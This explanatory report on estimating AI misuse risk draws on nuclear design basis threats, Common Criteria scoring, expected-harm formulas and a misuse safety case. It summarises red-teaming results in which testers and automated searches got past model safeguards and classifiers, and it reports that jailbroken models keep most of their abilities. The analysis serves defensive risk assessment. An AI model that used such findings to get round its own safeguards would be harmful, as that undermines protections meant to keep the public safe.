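Testers can still use an effort curve to estimate the probability that a particular attack will succeed if someone tries it. But they can't confidently predict from past records how many people will try or which methods they will choose.

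### Defining the attacker

Nuclear security avoids much of this problem by specifying the attacker. A design basis threat describes an adversary that a site must be able to defeat, including the number of attackers, their weapons, tools and skills, and whether an insider is helping them.

The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) explains how a government can write a design basis threat. Officials first use intelligence and records of past incidents to list potential adversaries. They keep those who could cause unacceptable radiological harm and might want to. When they judge what an adversary could do, they ignore the site's existing protection. Otherwise they might exclude an attacker because of a fence, and the operator might later remove the fence because no listed attacker made it necessary.

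The officials then group the remaining adversaries into types. They shouldn't simply combine the largest team, the best weapons and the most skilled hackers on the list, because the description has to fit an adversary that could exist. Next they adjust the description for policy reasons. Uncertainty and the need for public confidence tend to make the assumed attacker stronger, while concern about cost can make it weaker. Finally, they adapt the description to the particular site.

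The operator uses the result to write attack scenarios and design protection against them. Each scenario includes the attackers' likely route, the time each barrier would delay them and the probability of detecting them. Suppose sensors on a fence detect intruders, who then need 2 minutes to reach a building, 4 to get through its wall and 5 to open a vault. If guards take 9 minutes to arrive, they get there 2 minutes before the vault opens.

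If an insider switches off the fence sensors, the first alarm sounds only after the intruders have broken through the wall. They then need only 5 more minutes, so the guards arrive 4 minutes too late. The barriers are as strong as before, but their delay, like a safe's, helps only if someone knows about the attack in time to respond. A design basis threat that left out insiders would have missed this weakness.

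US regulators test nuclear power plants with mock attacks at least once every three years. The mock attackers do the same job as a red team for an AI model, except that the design basis threat sets how strong an attacker they imitate.

The IAEA suggests that governments write a design basis threat for targets whose theft or sabotage could do the most harm. For less dangerous material, they can use a simpler description of the threat that isn't specific to one site, and turn it into a fixed list of security measures. The IAEA gives 12 to 18 months as an example interval for reviewing either description.

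### Scoring an attack

A manufacturer of security chips or software can't post guards around every copy of its product. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of such products, instead scores how much an attack demands of the attacker. Its evaluation manual gives points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, rising to 19 for more than six months |
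| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made types 9 |

The total shows how capable the attacker has to be, and the easiest attack that works determines which attackers the product can resist:

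| Total for the easiest attack | Attacker needed | Strongest attacker the product resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None (no rating) |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High |

Suppose the easiest attack on a chip takes an expert three weeks. The expert needs a restricted design document, moderate access to samples of the chip and specialised laboratory equipment. The score is

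4 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 21.

Only a High attacker could carry out this attack, so the chip resists Moderate attackers. The score combines some of the same inputs as Schechter's cost to break, but in points instead of dollars.

The same table can give equal scores to the two jailbreaks that AISI timed at 10 minutes and more than 7 hours. If the second took less than a day, both score 0 for time and 6 for requiring an expert. If the attacker needs only public information, an ordinary account and a standard computer, the other factors add nothing. Both models then score 6 and get no rating, although one took more than 40 times as long to break.

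The table was not designed for this comparison. Its time scale runs from a day to more than six months, while jailbreaks of current models may take hours, so a scale for AI safeguards would need finer divisions at the lower end. The access factor is more useful. If the developer banned accounts quickly enough to make access "moderate", the total would rise to 10, and the model would barely qualify as resistant to Basic attackers.

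### Combining difficulty with harm

A Common Criteria score measures only how difficult an attack is, so buyers and regulators have to decide how much resistance they need. Governments often require the highest level, resistance to High attackers, for the chips in passports. Some other standards include the amount of harm in the assessment.

ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars published in 2021, rates the possible harm from an attack as severe, major, moderate or negligible, and separately rates how feasible the attack is. One of its methods for rating feasibility uses nearly the same points as Common Criteria, and a total of 21 means low feasibility. The manufacturer combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, an attack with severe consequences has a risk value of 5 if its feasibility is high, 3 if low and 2 if very low. The manufacturer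 then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

For aircraft, the joint American and European standard DO-356A/ED-203A keeps the severity classes that engineers use for accidents, such as major, hazardous and catastrophic. It considers how difficult an attack would be and how effective the protection is, instead of limiting an event's probability per flight hour. The standard requires much stronger protection against an attack that could cause a catastrophe than against one that could only inconvenience the crew.

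IEC 62443, a set of standards for industrial control systems such as those in factories and power plants, defines its security levels by describing the attacker:

| Level | The system protects against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Deliberate attacks with sophisticated means, moderate resources, specialist skills and moderate motivation |
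| 4 | Deliberate attacks with sophisticated means, extensive resources, specialist skills and high motivation |

The operator divides a plant into zones and chooses a level for each based on the harm an attack there could cause. A system that controls a dangerous chemical reaction might need level 3 or 4, while one that records deliveries might need only level 1.

These approaches describe attackers differently, but they all require a system to resist stronger attackers when a successful attack would do more harm. An AI developer could apply this principle separately to each kind of misuse. Safeguards against minor fraud might only have to stop casual users, while safeguards against help with biological weapons would have to stop skilled and persistent attackers. Some developers already use graded security levels of this kind to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model)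 from theft.

Unlike Common Criteria's point system, IEC 62443 also treats motivation as part of the attacker's strength. Two equally skilled people may be willing to put in very different amounts of effort, and the one prepared to work on a jailbreak for a month is more dangerous.

### Objections to defined attackers

Critics object that choosing which attacker to defend against is a political judgement. Operators pay more to defend against a stronger design basis threat, so they have a reason to argue for a weaker one. In 2006, the US Government Accountability Office found that Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff had removed some weapons from a draft of the threat after the nuclear industry objected. The office said this made it appear that staff had based the change on what the industry thought it could feasibly defend against rather than on what terrorists might do.

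Limits on accidents involve political judgements too, as the Canvey Island decision shows. A written description of the assumed attacker makes the choice explicit. To limit the industry's influence, the IAEA advises officials to document why they excluded an adversary, and it leaves the final decision to a government authority, not the operator. But governments keep the details secret so that attackers can't plan around them, so the public can't check whether the assumed attacker is strong enough. AI developers could probably be more open, because publishing the skill and hours they assume would reveal much less than publishing the number of guards at a nuclear site.

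Attack scores are also subjective. If another evaluator thought that the chip attack would take two weeks and need only public information, the score would be

2 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 16.

The chip would then resist only Enhanced-Basic attackers, one level lower than before. Adding points also assumes that one factor can make up for another, so a long attack by a beginner can get the same score as a quick one by an expert. Evaluators can reduce disagreements by scoring the same reference attacks and publishing shared guidance, as the smart card industry does. Testers would find it harder to agree on scores for AI safeguards at first, because they have far fewer past cases to compare.

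Another objection concerns attackers stronger than the defined one. The IAEA gives the government the main responsibility for stopping them, with help from the operator. This is reasonable for a power plant, because the operator can't be expected to defeat a foreign army, the government has soldiers and intelligence agencies, and an attack on a physical site is hard to miss. The same division would leave a larger gap for AI models. A government might not find out that a foreign intelligence service had jailbroken a public model until long after the service had what it wanted, and only the developer may be able to see the attack as it happens.

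The definition of an attacker can also become outdated. Reviews every 12 to 18 months may be too slow for AI, since AISI jailbroke two models released six months apart and found one far harder to break than the other. The guide allows officials to deal with urgent new threats before the next review. It also suggests that governments consider designing new sites to withstand stronger attackers than they currently expect, because later upgrades can be expensive. Developers could likewise leave a margin above the strongest attack known at release.

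A design basis threat usually describes one attack at a time. Most nuclear sites will never face a serious attack, but thousands of people may try to jailbreak a popular AI model in the same month. If its safeguards stop 99% of attackers of the defined strength, about ten out of every 1,000 will get through. The design basis threat specifies each attacker's strength, but not the number of attackers or how much harm those who succeed could do.

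## How can an effort curve be turned into an estimate of harm?

To turn an effort curve into an estimate of harm, a developer also needs to know how many people would put in each level of effort and what they could do with the model's help. The arithmetic is simple, but these inputs are hard to estimate, especially the number of people who would keep trying for months.

### The expected-harm sum

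The developer first groups attackers by how much effort they would spend. The expected harm from each group is

number of attackers × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance of then causing the harm × size of the harm.

Adding up the groups gives the expected harm from people who use the model. Some of them might have caused the harm anyway, so the developer subtracts what they would have done without the model. If group i has n attackers, who get past the safeguards with probability s and then cause harm of size D with probability h, or with probability k without the model, the added harm is

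Σ nᵢ × sᵢ × (hᵢ − kᵢ) × D.

Suppose 1,000 people want to cause a particular kind of disaster. Most would give up after a day, but a few would work on it for a hundred days. Nobody could succeed without the model, so k is zero. A developer is considering release A, whose safeguards stop everyone who tries for only a day.

| Effort before giving up | Attackers | Chance of harm once past the safeguards | Expected events without safeguards | Chance of getting past release A | Expected events under release A |
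|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 900 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 days | 90 | 1% | 0.9 | 2% | 0.018 |
| 100 days | 10 | 10% | 1.0 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 2.8 | | 0.918 |

The safeguards stop about 989 of the 1,000 attackers but prevent only two thirds of the expected events. The ten most persistent people account for 98% of the remaining risk. Doubling the number of one-day attackers would not change the estimate for release A, but doubling the number of hundred-day attackers would raise it to 1.818.

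A developer who used averages would underestimate the harm. The average attacker has a 1.08% chance of getting past release A's safeguards and, once past any safeguards, a 0.28% chance of causing harm. Multiplying these gives 1,000 × 0.0108 × 0.0028 = 0.03 events, about a thirtieth of the correct figure. The people most likely to get past the safeguards are also the most likely to cause harm afterwards, and multiplying the averages ignores this.

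Terrorism analysts have argued over the same problem. The US Department of Homeland Security set priorities by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. Cox (2008) examined the limits of this formula in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) object that the formula leaves out correlations between its terms, which can be strong enough to reverse the ranking of two risks. Doing the calculation separately for each group, as in the table, avoids this error if the groups are chosen well.

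The estimate should subtract the harm attackers would have caused without the model, but only for those who get past the safeguards. Suppose each attacker's chance of causing harm without the model is a tenth of the listed chance. The added harm under release A is then 10% below 0.918, or 0.826 events. Subtracting the baseline for all 1,000 people (0.28 events) would understate the added harm, because those who never get past the safeguards can still try without the model.

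### The 2025 misuse safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a given use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could build one around an estimate of expected harm. The developer chooses a threshold T, such as a number of expected deaths or dollars of damage per year, and tries to show that the AI assistant adds less expected harm than T. Developers usually describe risk levels in words, so they first have to convert them into numbers.

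The safety case covers only novice actors, whom Clymer and colleagues define as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The highest minimum cost of a universal jailbreak in the *AI Security Leaderboard* is $14,200, less than half that limit, so a novice might be able to afford one.

In the safety case, an "attempt" means a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, and the model assumes that nobody succeeds faster. In the example above, only the ten people who would spend a hundred days would count. Leaving out the others would miss 2% of the expected events under release A, but 64% of those without safeguards. The cut-off is therefore reasonable only if short attempts are almost hopeless, as they may be for building a weapon but not for many cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues say their approach is hard to justify where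 a few requests could cause significant harm.

### From the red team's results to a time cost

To measure the safeguards, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to the harm. Each member of a red team then tries to get useful answers to as many of them as possible. A grader scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. This gives each red-teamer a curve showing how many requests they had fulfilled after each amount of time.

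The developer tries to make the red team at least as effective as a novice attacker. It hires people with a record of getting past safeguards, pays bonuses for success and replaces those who do much worse than the rest. Nobody on the team owns shares in the company. Red-teamers can start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs answers to particular questions in a particular order. They also learn the score of each answer they submit, whereas a novice might waste weeks on a wrong one.

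Account bans would interrupt the test, so the developer measures the delay they cause separately. In the main test, the system flags when it would have banned a red-teamer and adds time to their score. A different team finds out how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't try. Suppose a red-teamer needs four days to fulfil 20 requests and would have been banned three times. If a new account takes five days to get, the recorded time is 4 + 3 × 5 = 19 days.

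The developer then combines the adjusted curves and extends them beyond the length of the test. This gives E(r), the time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests. E(r) is a probability distribution because red-teamers differ. Clymer and colleagues don't prescribe a formula for the extrapolation, and they recommend continuing the tests after release partly because extrapolating is so difficult. Extrapolation errors matter most for persistent attackers, who may spend far longer than any test lasts. The statistical methods tested so far don't cover attackers who learn from their failures, as a person working for months surely would.

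### The uplift model

The next step is to estimate how the extra time changes the attacker's chance of success. Experts draw two time-cost curves, which give the probability that an attempt succeeds after t days of work: one for a world without the assistant, p_none(t), and one for an assistant with no safeguards, p_pre(t). Tests of the model's dangerous abilities inform the second curve.

Suppose a novice would make Q requests a day to the assistant if nothing blocked them. They would finish r requests in r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress also takes E(r) days of evasion, so the new curve satisfies

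p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

At two requests a day, for example, 60 requests take 30 days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another 45 days, the attacker needs 75 days to reach the chance of success that 30 days would have given without safeguards.

The experts also estimate a willingness-to-pay distribution, w(t), which describes how long attackers would work before giving up. With a attempts per year and damage D per success, the annual risk is

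R = a × D × ∫ p(t) w(t) dt.

The developer calculates R with p_post and again with p_none. The difference is the uplift that the safety case compares with T. (The published formula for the risk without an assistant contains p_pre, apparently a misprint, since the definitions call for p_none.)

The following numbers are invented to show the calculation. Attackers make 20 attempts a year, each success does $100 million of damage, and every day of useful work with the assistant requires another day and a half to get past its safeguards. An attacker with 30 days can therefore do 12 days of useful work, which is too few to succeed. One with 75 days can do 30, and one with 150 days can do 60, which gives a 6% chance of success.

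| Time before giving up | Attempts per year | Success without the assistant | Success with no safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 75 days | 6 | 1% | 8% | 2% |
| 150 days | 2 | 3% | 15% | 6% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.12 | 1.02 | 0.24 |

Without safeguards, the assistant would add 0.90 successes a year, or $90 million of expected damage. With them, it would add 0.12 successes, or $12 million. If T is $10 million, the developer can't release the assistant until it strengthens the safeguards or limits access. After release, the developer would keep testing and recalculate the expected damage as new jailbreaks appear.

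A single attacker can change the conclusion. If only one person a year would spend 150 days, the added damage would be $9 million and the assistant would pass. With four such people, the added damage would be $18 million.

### What the uplift model assumes

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They say that some are false, but that developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Some assumptions are easier to make conservative than others.

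The model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year. Strong safeguards might discourage people from starting, in which case the model overstates the risk. But a capable assistant might also encourage people who would otherwise never have tried, and the developer would then have to raise the assumed number to account for them.

The risk model also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not the assistant has safeguards. A real attacker could give up on a request that the safeguards block well and look for the answer in a textbook or another AI model. Getting past the safeguards would then take less time than E(r) implies. The assistant affects risk in the model only by changing how long attackers take, which leaves out the possibility that the assistant also makes each success more damaging.

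Attempts are independent in the model, although one published jailbreak could help many attackers at once. The expected number of successes would still be correct if the developer estimated each attacker's chances correctly. But the successes would be more likely to happen close together, and a government might find five disasters in one year much harder to handle than one a year for five years.

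Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also warn that very cautious estimates could burden companies with false alarms. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the safety case as one possible way to connect safeguard tests to release decisions. The safety case's main advantage over a bare requirement, such as 100 hours of red-teaming, is that it links the hours to harm in explicit steps that critics can dispute.

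### How much effort would attackers spend?

How much effort attackers are willing to spend is probably the weakest input. In the safety case, it comes from a survey of experts, because very few people have spent months trying to cause a mass-casualty disaster. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, since investigators are more likely to learn about people who acted or got caught than about those who gave up.

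Even a perfect record of past cases might be too small to show how many attackers are highly persistent. Suppose investigators studied 100 would-be attackers and found that none had persisted for a hundred days. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of such people could still be that persistent. Among 1,000 attackers, that would be 30 people instead of the ten in the first example, and release A's expected number of events would be about 2.7.

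Expert judgement can fill the gap, but it has known biases. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure and so overestimate how likely it is to happen again. One well-publicised plot could raise every expert's estimate, and averaging the estimates would not remove the error.

The effort attackers are willing to spend may also depend on the safeguards. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of getting it. As costs fall, more actors find it worth acquiring, so controls can weaken even if policy stays the same. Measures that raise the cost mainly affect actors for whom value and cost are nearly equal. A safeguard that adds a week of work might deter many people who value the result at about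 a week's effort, but have almost no effect on someone prepared to spend a year.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) goes further and treats effort as the attacker's response to the defence. An attacker and a defender race to find the same vulnerability, and the attacker chooses how hard to search. The attacker gives up completely when

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ v × r / c,

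where the two rates are the defender's, v is the value of the vulnerability to the attacker, r is how productive the attacker's search is, and c is the cost of searching. If an attacker values success twice as much, the defender has to double the product of the two rates to deter them. Before that point, better defence can make the attacker work harder to stay in the race, although the chance of a successful attack doesn't rise. A fixed willingness-to-pay distribution can't represent this behaviour.

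An attacker's patience affects skill and timing as well as total effort. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough. A patient attacker succeeds more often than an impatient one facing the same defences, so an analyst can't state an attack's chance of success without knowing how long the attacker was prepared to wait.

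Skill and budget are probably correlated, because people with training are more likely to have equipment, money and colleagues. But a beginner might have a year to spend on an attack, and a trained biologist might have only a weekend. A careful estimate would therefore group attackers by both skill and budget, which requires estimating the sizes of many more groups from the same scarce evidence.

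The safety case avoids part of this problem by excluding skilled attackers. How safe that is depends on how much they need the model. Suppose the 1,000 attackers in the first example were joined by one expert, who had a 95% chance of getting past release A and a 50% chance of then causing harm. The expert would add 0.475 events, about half as many as everyone else combined. But if the expert had a 40% chance of causing harm without the model, the added harm would be only 0.95 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.095 events.

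Baselines like that 40% are also uncertain. In biology, experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said it is hard to measure how much AI helps because data are uncertain, environments differ and success depends partly on hands-on laboratory knowledge. Someone who lacks that knowledge can fail to carry out a procedure even if they know every step.

### Quantitative models of cyber risk

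Cybercrime provides more data than bioterrorism, since criminals attack companies every day. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates annual damage as

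number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose ten ransomware groups each attack 200 small companies a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The annual damage is then 10 × 200 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $100 million. For the SaferAI models, the researchers divide an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers. They estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the one before it succeeded, then multiply these chances to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If five steps each succeed 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 8% of the time. An AI that raised the success rate of each step to 70% would more than double the success rate of the whole attack, to 17%.

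To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked experts how each input would change if a model could solve particular tasks from two public cybersecurity benchmarks. They approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts gave their estimates and ranges, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. This took so long that the researchers used human experts for only one of the nine scenarios. For the others, they instructed an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts.

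The models suggested that the best AI available in late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. No single input explained most of the increase. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attackers, while in others it mainly made attacks more successful or more damaging. This is evidence against the uplift model's simplifying assumption that AI only saves time. However, the estimates are old for this field, and current AI models are much more capable.

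The human and simulated experts agreed fairly well about probabilities, differing by less than 6% on average. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. Their estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also differed more among themselves about quantities than about probabilities, and one gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline they had been shown. A developer needs quantities like the number of attackers for the expected-harm sum.

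Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, which leaves out the chance of getting past safeguards. They suggest that later versions could multiply the result by the probability of access. An effort curve could supply that probability, but using a single average would repeat the error in the release A example. The probability would have to differ between an amateur and a state agency, and between attackers of the same type who would put in different amounts of effort.

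The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They see more value in comparing scenarios and in publishing numbers so that experts can find exactly where they disagree.

### Updating an estimate with new evidence

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, criticise developers' existing cyber thresholds for treating risk as a yes-or-no question. They propose using Bayesian networks instead. These are diagrams in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. New evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the others.

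A very small network might have one node for whether a model's safeguards are strong, a second for whether a red team breaks them, and a third for annual damage. Suppose the developer begins with a 70% belief that the safeguards are strong. A red team would break strong safeguards 10% of the time and weak ones 60% of the time. If the red team fails, the probability that the safeguards are strong rises to

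(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 84%.

If expected damage is $5 million a year with strong safeguards and $50 million with weak ones, the red team's failure lowers the network's estimate of annual harm from $18.5 million to $12.2 million. A success would have raised the estimate to $37.4 million.

Expert opinion can go into the same network. Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting a judgement as if it came from a certain number of observed cases. For example, an expert might think 1% of attackers would persist for a hundred days, and that judgement might be given the weight of 200 cases. If investigators then studied 50 real attackers and found two who persisted that long, the combined estimate would be (2 + 2) / (200 + 50) = 1.6%. When real cases are this rare, the estimate depends heavily on the weight given to the expert.

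Bayesian networks can make assumptions visible and keep estimates current, but they can't make up for missing data. Jackson and colleagues note that experts often disagree about threats that haven't happened yet, and that security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports to sell products. They propose checking whether a network predicts later incidents. They also say that society, not a statistical method, has to decide how much risk is intolerable.

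### The case against trusting the numbers

Some critics think better data would not solve the main problem. Brown and Cox argue that the probability of an attack depends on what the attacker knows, which the defender may have no way of finding out. An attacker can also use the defender's analysis. If a government ranks five possible attacks by likelihood and defends against the top two, an attacker who learns of the ranking may choose the third, so acting on the ranking can make it wrong.

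Their main example shows how this leads to bad decisions even when the analysis is secret. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%, and either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which would save 900,000 lives if the attack there succeeded, or protect both partly, which would save 800,000 at either. A standard analysis predicts attack B and recommends protecting only that target. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, and the attacker will then switch to A. Protecting only B's target saves an expected

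0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives,

while protecting both saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

Attackers of AI models can do this kind of research with little effort. They can test a jailbreak on harmless-looking requests before committing months to a project, and switch to another company's model if the jailbreak fails. A developer that considers only its own model when estimating risk may count attackers who would go elsewhere and miss those who arrive after a competitor improves its safeguards.

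The critics also doubt that experts can predict attackers' choices. Brown and Cox cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' probability judgements about what nations, combatants and political leaders would do were slightly less useful than random guesses. Barry Ezell, who had defended the standard method, replied that intelligence analysts already account for what terrorists know, but Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't account for information they don't have.

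Another objection is that an estimate includes only the harms that somebody thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that analysts can't list all the ways in which advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, so probabilities over a fixed list lose much of their meaning. The misuse safety case has the same weakness, because it relies on experts to confirm that the assistant could raise risk above T only through the one path to harm that the case covers.

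Carpenter and colleagues propose a process in which one team writes detailed disaster scenarios and insurance underwriters separately estimate their probability and cost. They cite a US exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The process would allow the estimate of total harm to include more kinds of harm, but the probabilities would still be judgements about unprecedented events.

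These objections apply most strongly to a single precise estimate, and less to a test of whether the developer's decision would stay the same under every plausible set of inputs. Brown and Cox recommend a similar approach, in which the defender lists the probability distributions consistent with what it knows and chooses the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

Suppose experts accept the other inputs for release A but can agree only that between two and 50 people would spend a hundred days on an attack. The expected number of events is then between about 0.2 and 4.5. Anywhere in that range, a limit of 0.1 events would rule out the release and a limit of five would permit it. With a limit of one, the decision would depend on how many such people exist, which further testing of the safeguards would not settle.

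## How does the cost of an attack change after release?

An effort curve measured before release covers only the attacks the testers knew and the safeguards the developer had at the time. After release, attackers share what they find and get better tools, which lowers the effort an attack takes. The developer raises it again by repairing weaknesses and banning accounts. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't do either, so the effort can only fall.

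### Sharing a jailbreak

Suppose it takes 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak and one hour to use it. If the finder shares it with 1,000 people and each uses it once, the total effort is 1,200 hours, or about 1.2 hours per person. Those people can use the jailbreak even if none of them could or would have spent 200 hours finding it.

Sharing a jailbreak helps the least persistent attackers most. In the earlier example of release A, a working jailbreak that everyone knew about would raise the expected number of events from 0.918 to 2.8, the same as with no safeguards. The ten people prepared to spend a hundred days would account for only about 5% of the increase, because most of them would have got past the safeguards anyway. The other 95% would come from less persistent people whom the safeguards had been stopping.

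A developer therefore needs to estimate how much effort the first person to find a jailbreak will need and how quickly the method will spread. If that person posts the jailbreak publicly, anyone can use it, but the developer can also see it and block it. If a criminal group keeps a jailbreak secret, fewer attackers can use it, but it may work for longer.

Attackers can keep some of the benefit of a public attack after developers patch it. Developers patch prompts that circulate widely, so FAR.AI adapted most of the techniques in its test from public sources instead of copying them. The *AI Security Leaderboard* explains that the underlying method often still works in a new form. The next attacker starts with a good idea of what to try, so a narrow patch may not restore the original cost of an attack.

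### More attackers and better tools

Far more people can attack a released model than tested it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that 16 researchers with relevant PhDs made 110 attack attempts on ChatGPT Agent before its release in July 2025, and that 16 of the attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Other testers also took part, and OpenAI says it spent more than 5,000 hours testing its biological safeguards across three campaigns. But users of a popular product can spend that many hours on jailbreaks in a day.

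If each skilled attacker has a 0.5% chance per month of finding a universal jailbreak, a red team of 20 would need ten months on average to find the first one, while 2,000 attackers would need about three days. The expected effort is 200 person-months in both cases. A curve of attack success against hours of work can therefore be accurate and still mislead readers about how long the safeguards will last.

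Public attackers also try things the developer protected less well. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says that a model can look robust in the safety report published at its release, only for people to quickly post harmful answers from it online.

Automation reduces the work of searching for attacks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute's red team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to one model until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. The team also got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. These are skilled government testers, but once somebody has written a search program, others can reuse it.

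AI models can help with the search too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used ChatGPT Agent to help find its own security flaws. FAR.AI used a jailbroken open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to draft the harmful requests for its test. As models improve, an attacker should be able to hand over more of this work to them, so a pre-release estimate of the hours a person needs for an attack may soon be too high.

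### Jailbroken models keep most of their abilities

A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, for instance because the model has to work through a long and confusing prompt. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. If it were large, it would protect the public even after an attacker got past the safeguards.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much 28 jailbreaks lowered the scores of Anthropic's Claude models. They used five sets of harmless biology questions in place of harmful ones, and tried ten ways of asking each question to avoid underestimating what an attacker could get. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% at maximum thinking effort.

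The automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 caused an even smaller loss, lowering Opus 4.6's score by about 2%. It got past Anthropic's classifiers on 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts, depending on the model. Versions that evaded the classifiers better did not make the answers worse.

The study is limited because it covers one company's models and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning. The average loss was 40% in a preliminary test on a longer task that the model carried out as an agent, so jailbreaks may still hamper some complex projects. But Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on any loss unless they have tested the particular model, jailbreak and task. When estimating expected harm, a developer should usually assume that an attacker who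 gets past the safeguards can use the model's full abilities.

### What raises the cost again

Developers can respond to new attacks in ways that a designer of locks or safes can't. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. It pays people who report jailbreaks and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls below what a novice attacker might spend. Anyone who repeatedly makes suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. Identity checks make it harder to open a new account, and staff report the worst cases to the police.

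Developers can also automate their own search for weaknesses. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an AI attacker that looks for ways to hijack the company's browser agent, so that OpenAI can fix the weaknesses before others exploit them. OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour.

Monitoring and bans probably do more to stop people from developing a jailbreak than from using a finished one. From May to August 2025, the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards with account bans switched off. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI says its monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker doing the same work, and that the company would eventually have banned them. But a finished jailbreak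 may set off no warnings, so someone who receives a copy can avoid most of this risk.

### Time to break and time to repair

How much protection a safeguard gives after release depends on how long attackers take to find a way past it and how long the developer takes to fix it. Suppose attackers need 30 days to find a method, everyone can use it until the developer repairs it, and the attackers then start again. If finding takes B days and repair takes R days, the model is open to attack for this share of the time:

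R / (B + R).

| Days to find | Days to fix | Methods found per year | Days open per year | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 11.4 | 23 | 6% |
| 30 | 20 | 7.3 | 146 | 40% |
| 300 | 20 | 1.1 | 23 | 6% |

If a model's safeguards take 30 days to break after each repair, the model is vulnerable for 23 days a year when repairs take 2 days and 146 when they take 20. To make up for the slower repair, the developer would have to make the safeguards ten times as hard to break. A pre-release test that measures only how long the safeguards take to break would give the same result for both repair times.

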